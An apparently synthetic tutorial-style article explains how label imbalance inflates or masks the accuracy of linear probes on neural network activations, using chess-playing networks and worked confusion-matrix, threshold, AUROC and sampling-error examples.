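# Label imbalance in probing datasets: how base rates distort probe scores and how to correct for it

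## What a probe measures and where base rates enter

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of a neural network's input (the concept) from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents, such as whether a language model's activations represent the truth or falsehood of a statement, or whether a chess network's activations represent that a king is under attack. A probe's score is most often its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly. Label imbalance arises when one answer to a yes/no concept is much more common than the other. It distorts accuracy because a classifier that ignores the activations and always gives the common answer will be right most of the time.

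*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, dates the earliest studies of this kind to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted linear classifiers to the layers inside a network.

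### The probing procedure

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, give a clean chess example. Their subject is Maia-2, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would choose. They run a position through the network and record a vector of 1,024 activations after each of its two transformer blocks. They repeat this for thousands of positions, and each position has a label: 1 if the concept holds on that board, 0 if it does not. Then they fit a logistic regression from vectors to labels. With $h$ for the vector of activations, the probe computes

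$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$, one for each activation, and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts "yes" when that value is above a decision threshold, usually 0.5.

The last step is to score the probe on examples not used to fit it. With 1,024 weights and a few thousand positions, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training set, so accuracy on that set means little. Jiao and colleagues use 70% of the positions for fitting, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the test. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, splits the data by whole games, fitting his probes on 10,000 games and testing them on another 10,000. This is safer because positions one move apart are nearly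 identical, and splitting by position can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Training updates the probe but leaves the network frozen, so the probe measures the network without changing it. Fitting a linear classifier in the usual way is a convex problem, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* notes, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. If two layers get different scores on the same positions, the difference most likely comes from their activations.

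### What a high score supports

If a network represents a concept, some direction in its activation space should separate positions that have the concept from those that lack it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) builds its methods on this principle. The probe's weight vector $w$ is such a direction, and when it also separates new positions, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes the concept in linearly readable form.

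Whether a king is in check already follows from where the pieces stand, and no layer can add information that the input lacks, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. But a layer can rearrange the information until a weighted sum is enough to read it off, which is why linear readability matters.

A high probe score does not show that the network uses the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this inference among the improper conclusions from probing. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. Or the probe may have found another feature that tends to occur with the concept.

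Probes could read concepts from the chess network Maia-2 about as accurately when it blundered as when it found the best move. Across 172 concepts, the probes of Jiao and colleagues averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second, and these figures barely changed as the researchers raised the skill setting from novice to expert. Over the same range, the network's rate of finding the best move rose from 14.4% in the lowest rating band to 89.4% in the highest. The size of that increase is partly due to Jiao and colleagues' choice of positions where the network switches from a blunder to the best move.

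A probe score cannot show that a model uses the information the probe decodes, so a researcher has to test for use by intervening on the model. Karvonen trained a language model on the text of chess games and fitted probes that classify the piece on each square with up to 99.6% accuracy. He then subtracted a probe's direction for one piece from the activations, in effect deleting the piece from the model's internal board, and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a real board without that piece. The intervention raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in his larger model, which is evidence that the model uses this information to choose moves.

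### Why chess is a convenient test bed

In chess, a program can label some concepts exactly, so no annotator has to judge them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) includes a short program that adds up the value of each side's pieces and returns "true" if the side to move is ahead. *Playing Dumb* defines its concepts the same way. For instance, its label for a knight fork is true if an unpinned knight attacks two or more of the opponent's rooks, queen and king.

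Exact labels matter more when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept is true in 1% of examples and a human annotator wrongly marks 1% of the others as true. About half of the "yes" labels would then be errors, and a perfect probe would look poor against them. Requiring exact labels also narrows the set of concepts. Jiao and colleagues use only concepts that a program can compute from the current board, which excludes planning over several moves.

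Human games also provide many examples. Karvonen used 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess. *Chessgames Statistics* describes a smaller collection of 1,913,303 games, which average 40.62 moves each. A chess "move" counts one turn by each side, so the collection contains about 155 million positions, including repeats. Even a concept that holds in one of every 10,000 positions would have about 15,000 examples.

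### Base rates and the majority baseline

A natural dataset, such as a set of positions from human games, keeps the label proportions of its real-world source. The base rate, written π, is the share of examples in a dataset for which the concept is true. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For a yes/no concept, it equals the larger of π and 1−π.

If the concept "the side to move is in check" holds in, say, 5% of positions, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without access to the network or even the board.

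Some concepts, such as checkmate, are far rarer. A blog post on cur.at analyses 2,197,113 human chess games, which average around 70 turns, counting each side's turn separately. A little over 50,000 of them end in checkmate. Since checkmate can occur only in a game's final position, it holds in roughly one position in 3,000, and a probe that always predicts "no" would have an accuracy of about 99.97%.

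The same concept can have very different base rates in different datasets. In *Discovered Motifs*, the side to move has more material in 61.5% of a set of winning chess positions and in 5.5% of a set of losing ones. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe to detect errors in a language model's medical reasoning, and errors make up 26.0% of its training set, 36.4% of one test set and 22.1% of another. The majority baselines are therefore 74.0%, 63.6% and 77.9%. An accuracy of 75% would exceed the baseline on the first test set but fall below it on the second.

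*Probing Classifiers* writes a probe's performance as a function of the network, the probe, the network's training data and the probing dataset. Base rates are a property of the probing dataset, so changing the mix of positions in the test set can change the accuracy even when the weights of the network and the probe stay the same.

Some studies show the baseline alongside the score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) plots probe accuracy at each layer, with a dotted line for each concept's majority baseline, so readers can see the margin between them.

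### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Accuracy counts true positives and true negatives together, and it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. The invented counts below show all four separately for 1,000 positions, 50 of which are in check.

| | Probe answers "yes" | Probe answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
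| Not in check | 38 false positives (FP) | 912 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

All the common rates come from these four cells:

- True positive rate (TPR), or recall: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%. The probe finds four checks in five.
- True negative rate (TNR): TN / (TN + FP) = 912 / 950 = 96%.
- False positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) = 38 / 950 = 4%, which is 1 − TNR.
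- Precision: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 78, or about 51%. Just over half of the "yes" answers are correct.
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all = 952 / 1,000 = 95.2%.

TPR and TNR are each computed within one row of the table, so neither would change if the dataset held twice as many positions without a check and the probe misclassified them at the same rate. Precision is computed down a column, so it combines counts from both rows. The doubling would raise false positives from 38 to 76 and lower precision to about 34%, while accuracy would rise slightly to 95.6%.

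A classifier that always answers "no" has a TPR of 0%, a TNR of 100% and an accuracy of 95.0%. Its precision is undefined because it never answers "yes". The probe in this example finds 80% of all checks, but its accuracy of 95.2% is only 0.2 percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, is 88% for the probe and 50% for that classifier. Jiao and colleagues report a similar 96%, but their datasets hold equal numbers of positive and negative positions, so their majority baseline is 50% rather than 95%.

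### Three questions inside one accuracy figure

People use a single accuracy figure to judge whether the information is present in the activations, how well this particular classifier extracts it, and how useful the classifier's answers would be when labels occur at their natural frequencies.

Whether the information is present is a property of the layer. The invented counts show that it is present, because a probe answering "yes" at 78 random positions would find about 4 of the 50 checks, while this one finds 40. Accuracy barely reflects that difference. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes language models for the decision to intervene in a conversation, warns for this reason that accuracy under severe imbalance can understate what the activations hold. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives a real comparison for check. The linear probe scored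 1.00 on a trained chess model, while neither the probe nor the alternative methods scored above 0.13 on the same architecture with random weights. Plain accuracy could not have produced such a gap, because a constant "no" would have scored high on both networks.

Extraction depends on the fitted classifier, including its threshold. Suppose that a higher threshold leaves the probe in the table with 20 true positives and 5 false positives. It now misses 30 of the 50 checks instead of 10, yet its accuracy rises from 95.2% to 96.5%, even though the activations are unchanged. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* checks for the extreme case, a probe that always predicts the more common label, and reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 for its probe that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. Barez and colleagues also advise against treating a low score as proof that a concept is absent, because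 it may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

A probe's usefulness depends on the base rate and the consequences of mistakes. Chess studies can mostly leave this question alone, since a few lines of code can find checks on a chessboard without error. It becomes pressing when a probe has to watch for something rare that no program can label. Despite the probe's 95.2% accuracy, anyone who had to review the 78 flags in the table would spend almost half the effort on false alarms. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that where monitoring is costly, a probe's recall at a false positive rate of 1% can matter more than a summary of its performance over all thresholds. On the invented chess data, that limit would allow 9 false alarms in 1,000 positions. The probe in the table has 38, so it would need a stricter threshold.

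## How much of an accuracy score the base rate explains

Accuracy is a weighted average of a probe's true positive rate and its true negative rate, and the base rate sets the weights. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a clinical study, derives this in an appendix. With $P$ positive and $N$ negative examples, the correct answers split by class:

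$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{P+N} = \frac{TP}{P}\cdot\frac{P}{P+N} + \frac{TN}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{P+N}$$

Here $TP/P$ is the TPR, $TN/N$ is the TNR, and $P/(P+N)$ is the base rate, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot TNR$$

For the invented check probe from the previous section, this gives 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.040 + 0.912, or 95.2%. With the same TNR, the probe would score 91.2% if it missed every check and 96.2% if it found them all. Raising recall from 0% to 100% therefore adds only five points of accuracy, about as much as raising TNR by five and a quarter points.

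Because accuracy is an average of the two rates, it must lie between them. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, build a consistency check for reported scores on this fact and try it on invented cases. They also turn the formula round to recover the base rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{accuracy} - TNR}{TPR - TNR}$$

For the check probe, this gives (0.952 − 0.96) / (0.80 − 0.96) = 0.05. A reader can therefore often work out a base rate that a paper leaves out, if the accuracy, TPR and TNR all come from the same test set and threshold. When TPR and TNR are close together, rounding makes the estimate useless.

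### What 96% and 80% can mean

Suppose one probe scores 96% on a concept with a base rate of 4%, and another scores 80% on a concept with a base rate of 50%. The formula shows which pairs of rates could have produced each score.

For the rare concept, a probe gets 96% accuracy with a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100%, with a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 97.9%, or with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 95.8%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the probe ever detects the concept.

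The 80% score is much more informative. With balanced classes, TPR and TNR must add up to 160%, so neither can be below 60%. A classifier that ignores the activations and answers "yes" at random to some fraction $q$ of positions has a TPR of $q$ and a TNR of $1-q$. These add up to 100% for any $q$, so its accuracy on balanced data is 50%. Unless the test set is tiny, a probe needs information about the concept to reach 80%.

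A similar calculation shows when a probe can beat the constant answer "no" on a concept that is true less than half the time. Subtracting the majority baseline from the accuracy leaves

$$\text{accuracy} - (1-\pi) = \pi\cdot TPR - (1-\pi)\cdot FPR$$

This is positive only if TPR/FPR is greater than $(1-\pi)/\pi$. At a base rate of 5%, the probe must flag positives at more than 19 times the rate it flags negatives. The check probe's ratio is 80/4 = 20, which is why it beat the baseline by only 0.2 points. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 99. Baygin and colleagues construct a screening model for that base rate. It finds 80 of the 100 positives among 10,000 examples and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives, so its ratio is 16. Its accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for always answering "no".

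Even with mild imbalance, always giving the majority answer can be more accurate than using a classifier that partly distinguishes the classes. Straube and Krell (2014), in *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?*, describe a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. With four negatives for every positive, its accuracy is 74%, while always answering "no" gives 80%.

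### One representation, two label mixes

In an idealised example, we can hold the representation fixed and change only the proportions of the labels. Suppose a probe's raw scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 1 for positives, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

In the idealised example with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best threshold is 0.5, midway between the means. 69.1% of positives score above it and 69.1% of negatives score below it, so accuracy is 69.1%. Real probes sometimes use the midpoint too. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept, fits its probes to 80% of each class and sets the threshold midway between the two classes' average scores.

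Now let positives make up 5% of the examples. To maximise accuracy, the probe should answer "yes" only where a score is more likely to come from a positive than from a negative. A positive produces a score $x$ more readily than a negative by a factor of $e^{x-1/2}$, but negatives are 19 times as common. The two effects cancel where

$$e^{x-1/2} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19, \qquad x = 0.5 + \ln 19 \approx 3.44$$

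*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the general result that the best threshold lies $\ln((1-\pi)/\pi)/d'$ above the midpoint between the two means, where $d'$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. Adding $d'/2$ gives the threshold's distance from the mean of the negatives. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* sets out this conversion.

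The new threshold is almost two and a half standard deviations above the average positive.

| | Balanced classes | 5% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.50 | 3.44 |
| TPR | 69.1% | 0.7% |
| FPR | 30.9% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 95.01% |
| Majority baseline | 50% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In 100,000 examples, the probe would find about 36 of the 5,000 positives and wrongly label about 27 negatives as positive. It would label nine more examples correctly than a classifier that always answers "no". Researchers would need a test set of roughly 300,000 examples for this gain in accuracy to reach twice its standard error.

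Logistic regression produces this extreme threshold by default. When fitted to plenty of examples at the natural base rate, it learns to output the probability that an example is positive, and in this model that probability passes 0.5 at a score of 3.44. Keeping the balanced threshold, a score of 0.5, would bring both TPR and accuracy back to 69.1%, leaving accuracy about 26 points below the baseline. A later section covers moving the threshold.

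AUROC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, is the same in both columns because it compares one example from each class, so it doesn't depend on how common each class is. The positive's score minus the negative's has mean 1 and variance 2, so it is above zero with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Baygin and colleagues confirm on simulated scores that AUROC doesn't change with the base rate. They took 100 positives and 100 negatives, repeated each negative 99 times, and got an AUROC of 0.866 before and after.

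### Two opposite errors

Label imbalance can make a probe look accurate even when it extracts almost no information about the attribute. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, probed word representations from BERT and fastText for grammatical attributes such as tense and number. On Latin, the probe's accuracy averaged slightly over 65%, but the majority baseline also averaged 65%. Their estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute, was close to zero. That estimate is a lower bound, so a better probe might have extracted more. The 65% accuracy, however, is not evidence that the representations encode Latin grammar.

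Imbalance can also make an informative probe look no better than a constant answer. The layer in the worked example separates the classes equally well under both label mixes, but at 5% positives the probe's accuracy is 95.01% and the constant answer's is 95%, so a reader would probably conclude that the concept is absent. The same problem occurs outside probing. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) forecasts, for each country and month, whether a leader will lose power by irregular means. One set of its predictions is 98.8% accurate, while always predicting that no leader will lose power this way is 99.8% accurate.

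A classifier can also score low on a rare class when the representations contain information that another classifier can extract. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that represent cells and compares their trained output layers with linear probes fitted to the same representations. It scores both by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a rare cell type called oligodendrocyte C, the output layer of one network, Geneformer, had an F1 of 0 under every training loss, while the probe reached 0.175. On another network, scGPT, the best output layer reached 0.329 and the probe 0.465. The probes had high recall and low precision, so they found many of the rare cells but also produced many false alarms. The study attributes some of the misses to the geometry of the representations, so the output layers were probably not the only problem.

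Reporting the majority baseline helps keep readers from mistaking an uninformative probe's high accuracy for a good result. But it doesn't help them recognize an informative probe whose accuracy only equals the baseline, and it may even lead them to dismiss that probe.

### False rankings across concepts, datasets and player strengths

When base rates differ, the concept with the highest probe accuracy may not be the one the network represents best, yet papers often list accuracies for many concepts side by side, and readers naturally compare them this way. In the idealised model, the probe for a concept with a base rate of 5% and class means one standard deviation apart has an accuracy of 95.0%. The probe for a second concept, with a base rate of 50% and class means two standard deviations apart, has an accuracy of 84.1%. The first concept's accuracy is eleven points higher even though its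 classes are less well separated, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.92 for the second.

Karvonen gives F1 scores for each type of chess piece, including scores from untrained networks with random weights. On an untrained eight-layer network, the probe scored 0.82 for empty squares and 0.48 for the opponent's bishops. Much of this gap is very likely due to empty squares being far more common than bishops, since at least half the board is always empty. Frequency can't explain all the differences between scores, because the probe scored 0.66 for the opponent's king, even though a side has only one. Kings tend to stand on predictable squares, so a probe can guess where they are. In the trained network, all three scores were between 0.98 and 1.00.

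Some studies that probe for many concepts avoid accuracy for this reason. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) tests for 78 properties of molecules, many of them very rare, and reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of the two classes. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the chess network, also uses macro F1 for its yes/no concepts, with probes trained on downsampled data and tested on an unbalanced set. A probe that always gives the same answer gets a low macro F1. But F1 depends on precision, which falls as a concept becomes rarer, so a ranking by macro F1 still partly reflects the base rates.

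A difference in base rate between datasets can produce a false ranking even when the concept and the probe's TPR and TNR are the same. Baygin and colleagues fix a classifier's TPR at 80% and its TNR at 90%, then lower the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. In chess, the base rate can depend on where the positions come from. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) probes networks on positions from their own games because small chess variants have no database of human games. A concept may be more or less common in those positions than in human play, so it would be unsafe to rank its scores against those from a human database.

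Comparisons across player strengths carry the same risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the side to move can capture an undefended piece in 20% of positions from beginners' games and 5% of positions from experts' games. A probe with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 96% in both groups would score 92.8% on the beginners' positions and 95.2% on the experts'. This gap comes entirely from the base rates, so it doesn't show that the network represents expert positions better. Subtracting the majority baseline reverses the order, with a margin of 12.8 points for beginners and 0.2 for experts, but that difference also comes only from the base rates. Measuring the reduction in error relative to the baseline, which the section on baselines covers, needs the same caution.

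Jiao and colleagues kept the base rate constant by using the same positions at all 11 skill levels and changing only the player rating given to the network. Differences in accuracy between levels therefore cannot come from the base rate. If the beginner positions had come from beginners' games and the expert positions from experts' games, a change in the mix of positions could have produced a trend or hidden one. For a typical concept, accuracy varied across the levels with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one level also stayed accurate at the others, with modest losses.

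### Comparing layers on one fixed dataset

Comparisons across layers are usually safer for the same reason. If every layer processes the same test positions, π is the same throughout, and the difference in accuracy between two layers is

$$\pi\cdot\Delta TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot\Delta TNR$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the change from one layer to the other. Any difference must come from the probes' rates. The same holds for checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues plotted probe results for AlphaZero by both layer and checkpoint. The concept "bishop pair" was clearest in middle to late layers, very late in training. A fixed test set lets researchers read such a plot without worrying that a peak comes from a change in the base rate.

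Imbalance still narrows the range of accuracy scores. A probe that does at least as well as the constant answer scores between $1-\pi$ and 100%, so at a base rate of 5% it can improve on that answer by at most five percentage points. The table extends the idealised model to four hypothetical layers, each with the best threshold for its label mix.

| Distance between class means | Accuracy, balanced classes | Accuracy, 5% positives | AUROC |
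|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 95.00% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 95.01% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 95.95% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 97.87% | 0.98 |

The order is the same in every column, but the 43-point range on balanced data shrinks to less than three points at 5% positives. It also shrinks unevenly: increasing the distance from 0 to 1 raises accuracy by 19 points on balanced data but by only a hundredth of a point at 5% positives. If a concept built up steadily across layers, a plot of accuracy by layer on such imbalanced data would look flat over the early layers and then rise, wrongly suggesting that the concept appears suddenly.

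With 2,000 test positions, the gain from the first row to the second would be a fifth of one position. Researchers can reduce the noise by comparing layers position by position, for instance with McNemar's test, which uses the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that this test requires paired data, so it can compare two layers on the same positions but not two different concepts.

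Accuracy can also rank layers in the wrong order even when the base rate is fixed. If 5% of positions are positive, and one layer's probe has recall ten points higher than its neighbour's but a true negative rate one point lower, its accuracy is 0.45 points lower. On a balanced set of positions, with the same two rates, its accuracy would be 4.5 points higher.

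## Counting labels in positions from human games

An accuracy score can't be judged without a base rate, which chess studies often omit. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* lists probe scores for check, forks, pins and a dozen other concepts, but not how often each is true. A researcher can run the labelling program and count the positives for each concept before training any probes. The counts show which concepts have enough examples to score, and how accurate a probe could be just by learning how common each label is.

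### The label audit

1. Apply every filter, then label all the positions that remain. Filters change the base rate. For one part of their study, Jiao and colleagues dropped the first ten turns of each game and every move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.
2. Count distinct positions as well as occurrences.
3. Count positives and negatives separately in the training, validation and test sets.
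4. If the probe labels squares, count each class on each square.
5. Count positives by move number.
6. Count positives per game, and the games that contain at least one.

The table shows part of such an audit for the label "the side to move is in check". The counts are invented examples for 1,000 games that average 70 positions each.

| Moves | Positions | In check | Base rate | Games with a check |
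|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0% | 180 |
| 11–25 | 27,000 | 1,000 | 3.7% | 520 |
| 26 onwards | 23,000 | 2,300 | 10.0% | 610 |
| All | 70,000 | 3,500 | 5.0% | 820 |

Check occurs in 5% of positions overall, but the rate is ten times as high in the late game as in the opening, so the move number alone gives a classifier some information about check. Dropping the first ten moves would raise the base rate to 6.6% and lower the majority baseline from 95% to 93.4%.

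### Frequencies from published counts and from the rules

Published statistics cover few of the concepts researchers probe for, but they do cover how games end. In a filtered set of 711,960 Lichess games from March 2014, *UniMaia* (2026) counts 193,718 checkmates (27.2% of games) and 4,868 stalemates. The human games in *Chess-World-Model* (2026) have about 68 positions each. If the Lichess games were that long, roughly one position in 250 would be checkmate and one in 10,000 would be stalemate.

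In the cur.at collection, about one position in 3,000 was checkmate, so checkmate is some twelve times as common in one database of human games as in the other. Much of the difference is probably due to the players' strength, since strong players usually resign before they are mated. A researcher who uses a base rate from another database could be wrong by an order of magnitude.

The rules determine a few other frequencies. Before White's first move, both sides have the bishop pair and full castling rights in every game. Neither side can be in check until White has made two moves. For most positions and most concepts, including pins and mate threats, the researcher has to run the labelling program over the games to find the frequency.

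### Where the skew comes from

Square labels are unevenly distributed in every chess position. The board has 64 squares and at most 32 pieces, so "empty" is the correct label for at least half the squares, and for 75% once 16 pieces have been captured. "White king" is correct for exactly one square (1.6%), and "white pawn" for at most eight (12.5%).

Labels for a particular piece on a particular square can be even rarer. *Measuring Progress* defines 768 concepts of the form "this piece is on this square", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Pawns can never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of these concepts are false in every legal position, and recall for them is undefined. Others, such as a white king on a square of Black's back rank, are possible but uncommon, and a sample of a few thousand positions may contain no examples.

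The opening adds a second skew, because the pieces start on known squares and leave them gradually. Each turn can take at most two pieces off their starting squares, so after three moves by each side, at least 20 of the 32 pieces are still where they started.

Players also repeat the same openings. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) collects opening positions, up to the 40th turn, from 26.4 million Lichess games. These positions occur about 993 million times in total, but only about 300 million are distinct. In a case study of 50 simulated games, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds that the positions stopped appearing in a database of master games after move nine, whereas early positions can occur thousands of times in the Lichess database.

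Removing duplicates removes mostly opening positions, which moves the base rate towards that of later play. The effect depends on what counts as a duplicate. McGrath and colleagues compared positions by their FEN strings, a standard text description of a chess position. A full FEN string includes two move counters, so the same board can count as new if players reach it one move later. *Chess-World-Model* compares the pieces and rule-related information, such as castling rights, but ignores both counters.

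Many concepts also depend on the phase of the game. A side that loses a bishop rarely gets the pair back, and castling rights never return. In *Measuring Progress*, linear probes on a chess model with random weights had an F1 of 0.82 for the bishop pair and 0.89 for castling rights, but 0.01 for forks and 0.00 for pins. The paper notes that scores can be high when a concept is correlated with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as the notation for castling. Counting labels at each move number would show in advance which concepts are correlated with it.

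The last source of skew is who played the games. Low-rated games are overrepresented in the training data of *Chessformer* (2026), which predicts human moves. *Chessformer* sampled up to ten games per skill level from each chunk of 20,000 games, to bring the levels closer to equal numbers. This helps a model learn from all players, but the resulting dataset has different base rates from the original database.

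### Leaving out pieces on their starting squares

The chess model in *Measuring Progress* reads a game as a string of moves. The length of the string predicts well which pieces are still on their starting squares, so a method can reconstruct much of an early position without any information about which moves were played. *Measuring Progress* therefore does not score pieces on their starting squares.

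They tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They used 1,000 games to find features that signalled a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. They then used these features to reconstruct the boards in another 1,000 games and scored the reconstructions by F1, excluding empty squares.

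Judging by linear probes, the model's first layer contains very little information about the board. A dictionary trained on that layer still reached an F1 of 0.52, but almost all of that score came from pieces on their starting squares. When those pieces were excluded, F1 fell to 0.01.

The linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers masked both the starting position and the empty squares, so its score barely depended on the easy labels, unlike the first-layer dictionary's. Without the masked scores, a reader could have taken the dictionary's 0.52 as evidence of a partial representation of the board.

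Masking also removes labels that a probe should be tested on. For example, a good representation of a game should record that a rook is still on its starting square at move 40. A researcher can instead keep such labels and report results on them separately for early and late positions. Another option, covered in the next section, is to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the square and the move number.

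### Squares and boards

A score per square can also look much better than the same result per board. One of Karvonen's probes labelled 99.2% of squares correctly. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares correct would be

$$0.992^{64} \approx 0.60$$

At the 99.6% of his best probe, the figure would be 77%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a probe that places a knight on the wrong square usually gets two squares wrong, the one it chose and the one where the knight stands. The share of fully correct boards can vary widely at the same per-square accuracy, so the researcher has to count those boards directly. At 99.2% per-square accuracy, a board has 0.512 errors on average. If no board had more than one error, 48.8% of boards would be fully correct. That share rises as the errors are concentrated on fewer boards, up to 99.2% if every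 board with an error were wrong on all 64 squares.

Studies of whether a layer represents the whole position need the per-board figure, and studies of one piece need recall for that piece. Plain per-square accuracy is the least informative of the three because it mostly reflects performance on empty squares.

### Rare positives set the uncertainty

Recall depends only on the positives, so their number limits how precisely anyone can measure it. For $P$ independent positives and a recall of $R$, the standard error is

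$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{P}}$$

The hypothetical check probe from the first section found 40 of the 50 checks in 1,000 positions, a recall of 80%. The standard error of that recall is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50}$, or 5.7 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 69% to 91%. The standard error of the probe's accuracy is only 0.7 points, because accuracy is computed over all 1,000 positions, 950 of which have no check. Adding another 10,000 positions without a check would shrink the standard error of the accuracy further but leave the uncertainty about recall unchanged.

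Halving the standard error takes four times as many positives. With 400 positives, it falls to two points. Getting 400 positives takes 8,000 positions at a base rate of 5%. For checkmate, which occurs at most once per game, it takes about 1,500 games from the Lichess set in *UniMaia*, or roughly 17,500 from the cur.at collection.

Even a large dataset can have too few examples in some subgroups. The overall test set for *Chessformer* contains only 205 positions rated above 2850, and the paper reports a margin of error of over 7% for them. Its developers added games from August and September 2025, up to a thousand for each rating interval, and ended with 1,087,778 positions. Requiring several conditions at once also reduces the number of usable examples. Jiao and colleagues had 1.15 million positions available for their experiments on move choice, but only 71 of their 172 concepts had at least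 500 positions where the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the novice setting blundered by ignoring it.

### Positions from the same game

These standard errors are valid only if each position is independent evidence, but a probe that misclassifies a pin in one position will probably misclassify it again a move later. AlphaZero's developers limited its training data to an average of 30 positions per game for this reason.

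The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of positions from each game and $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's results on two positions from the same game. The positions from one game count as $m$ independent positions if $\rho$ is 0, and as only one if $\rho$ is 1. The correlations in the table are illustrative, and a real study has to estimate its own.

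| Positions per game | $\rho = 0.02$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| 70 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 21.7 |

With all 70 positions from each game and a correlation of 0.1, the 70,000 positions in the audit carry about as much information as 8,900 independent ones, and standard errors are 2.8 times as large as the simple formula gives. Longer games increase the design effect slightly, from 7.9 to 9 for the roughly 81 positions per game that *Chessgames Statistics* implies.

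For recall, $m$ is the number of positives per game. The invented audit has 3,500 checks in 820 games, or 4.3 per game. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 2. If the 50 checks in the smaller example were grouped the same way, the standard error of recall would be 8 points instead of 5.7. When games contribute unequal numbers of positives, $m$ should be an average that gives larger groups more weight: $m = \sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number from game $i$. One game with a long run of checks can therefore raise $m$ considerably.

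The easiest remedy is to take fewer positions from more games. *Chessformer* samples 32 positions per game during training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which uses games played by computers, draws 10% of the games, then 10% of the positions in each, and removes duplicates until it has 10,000 distinct positions. A game of 70 positions would contribute seven, and these would tend to be further apart, which should lower $\rho$.

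For the positions that remain, the researcher should assign whole games to the training, validation or test set, as Karvonen did. Jiao and colleagues describe shuffling positions and do not mention grouping them by game. They used at most 10,000 positions per concept from a very large database, so probably few pairs come from the same game, but shuffling positions from a few hundred games would be risky.

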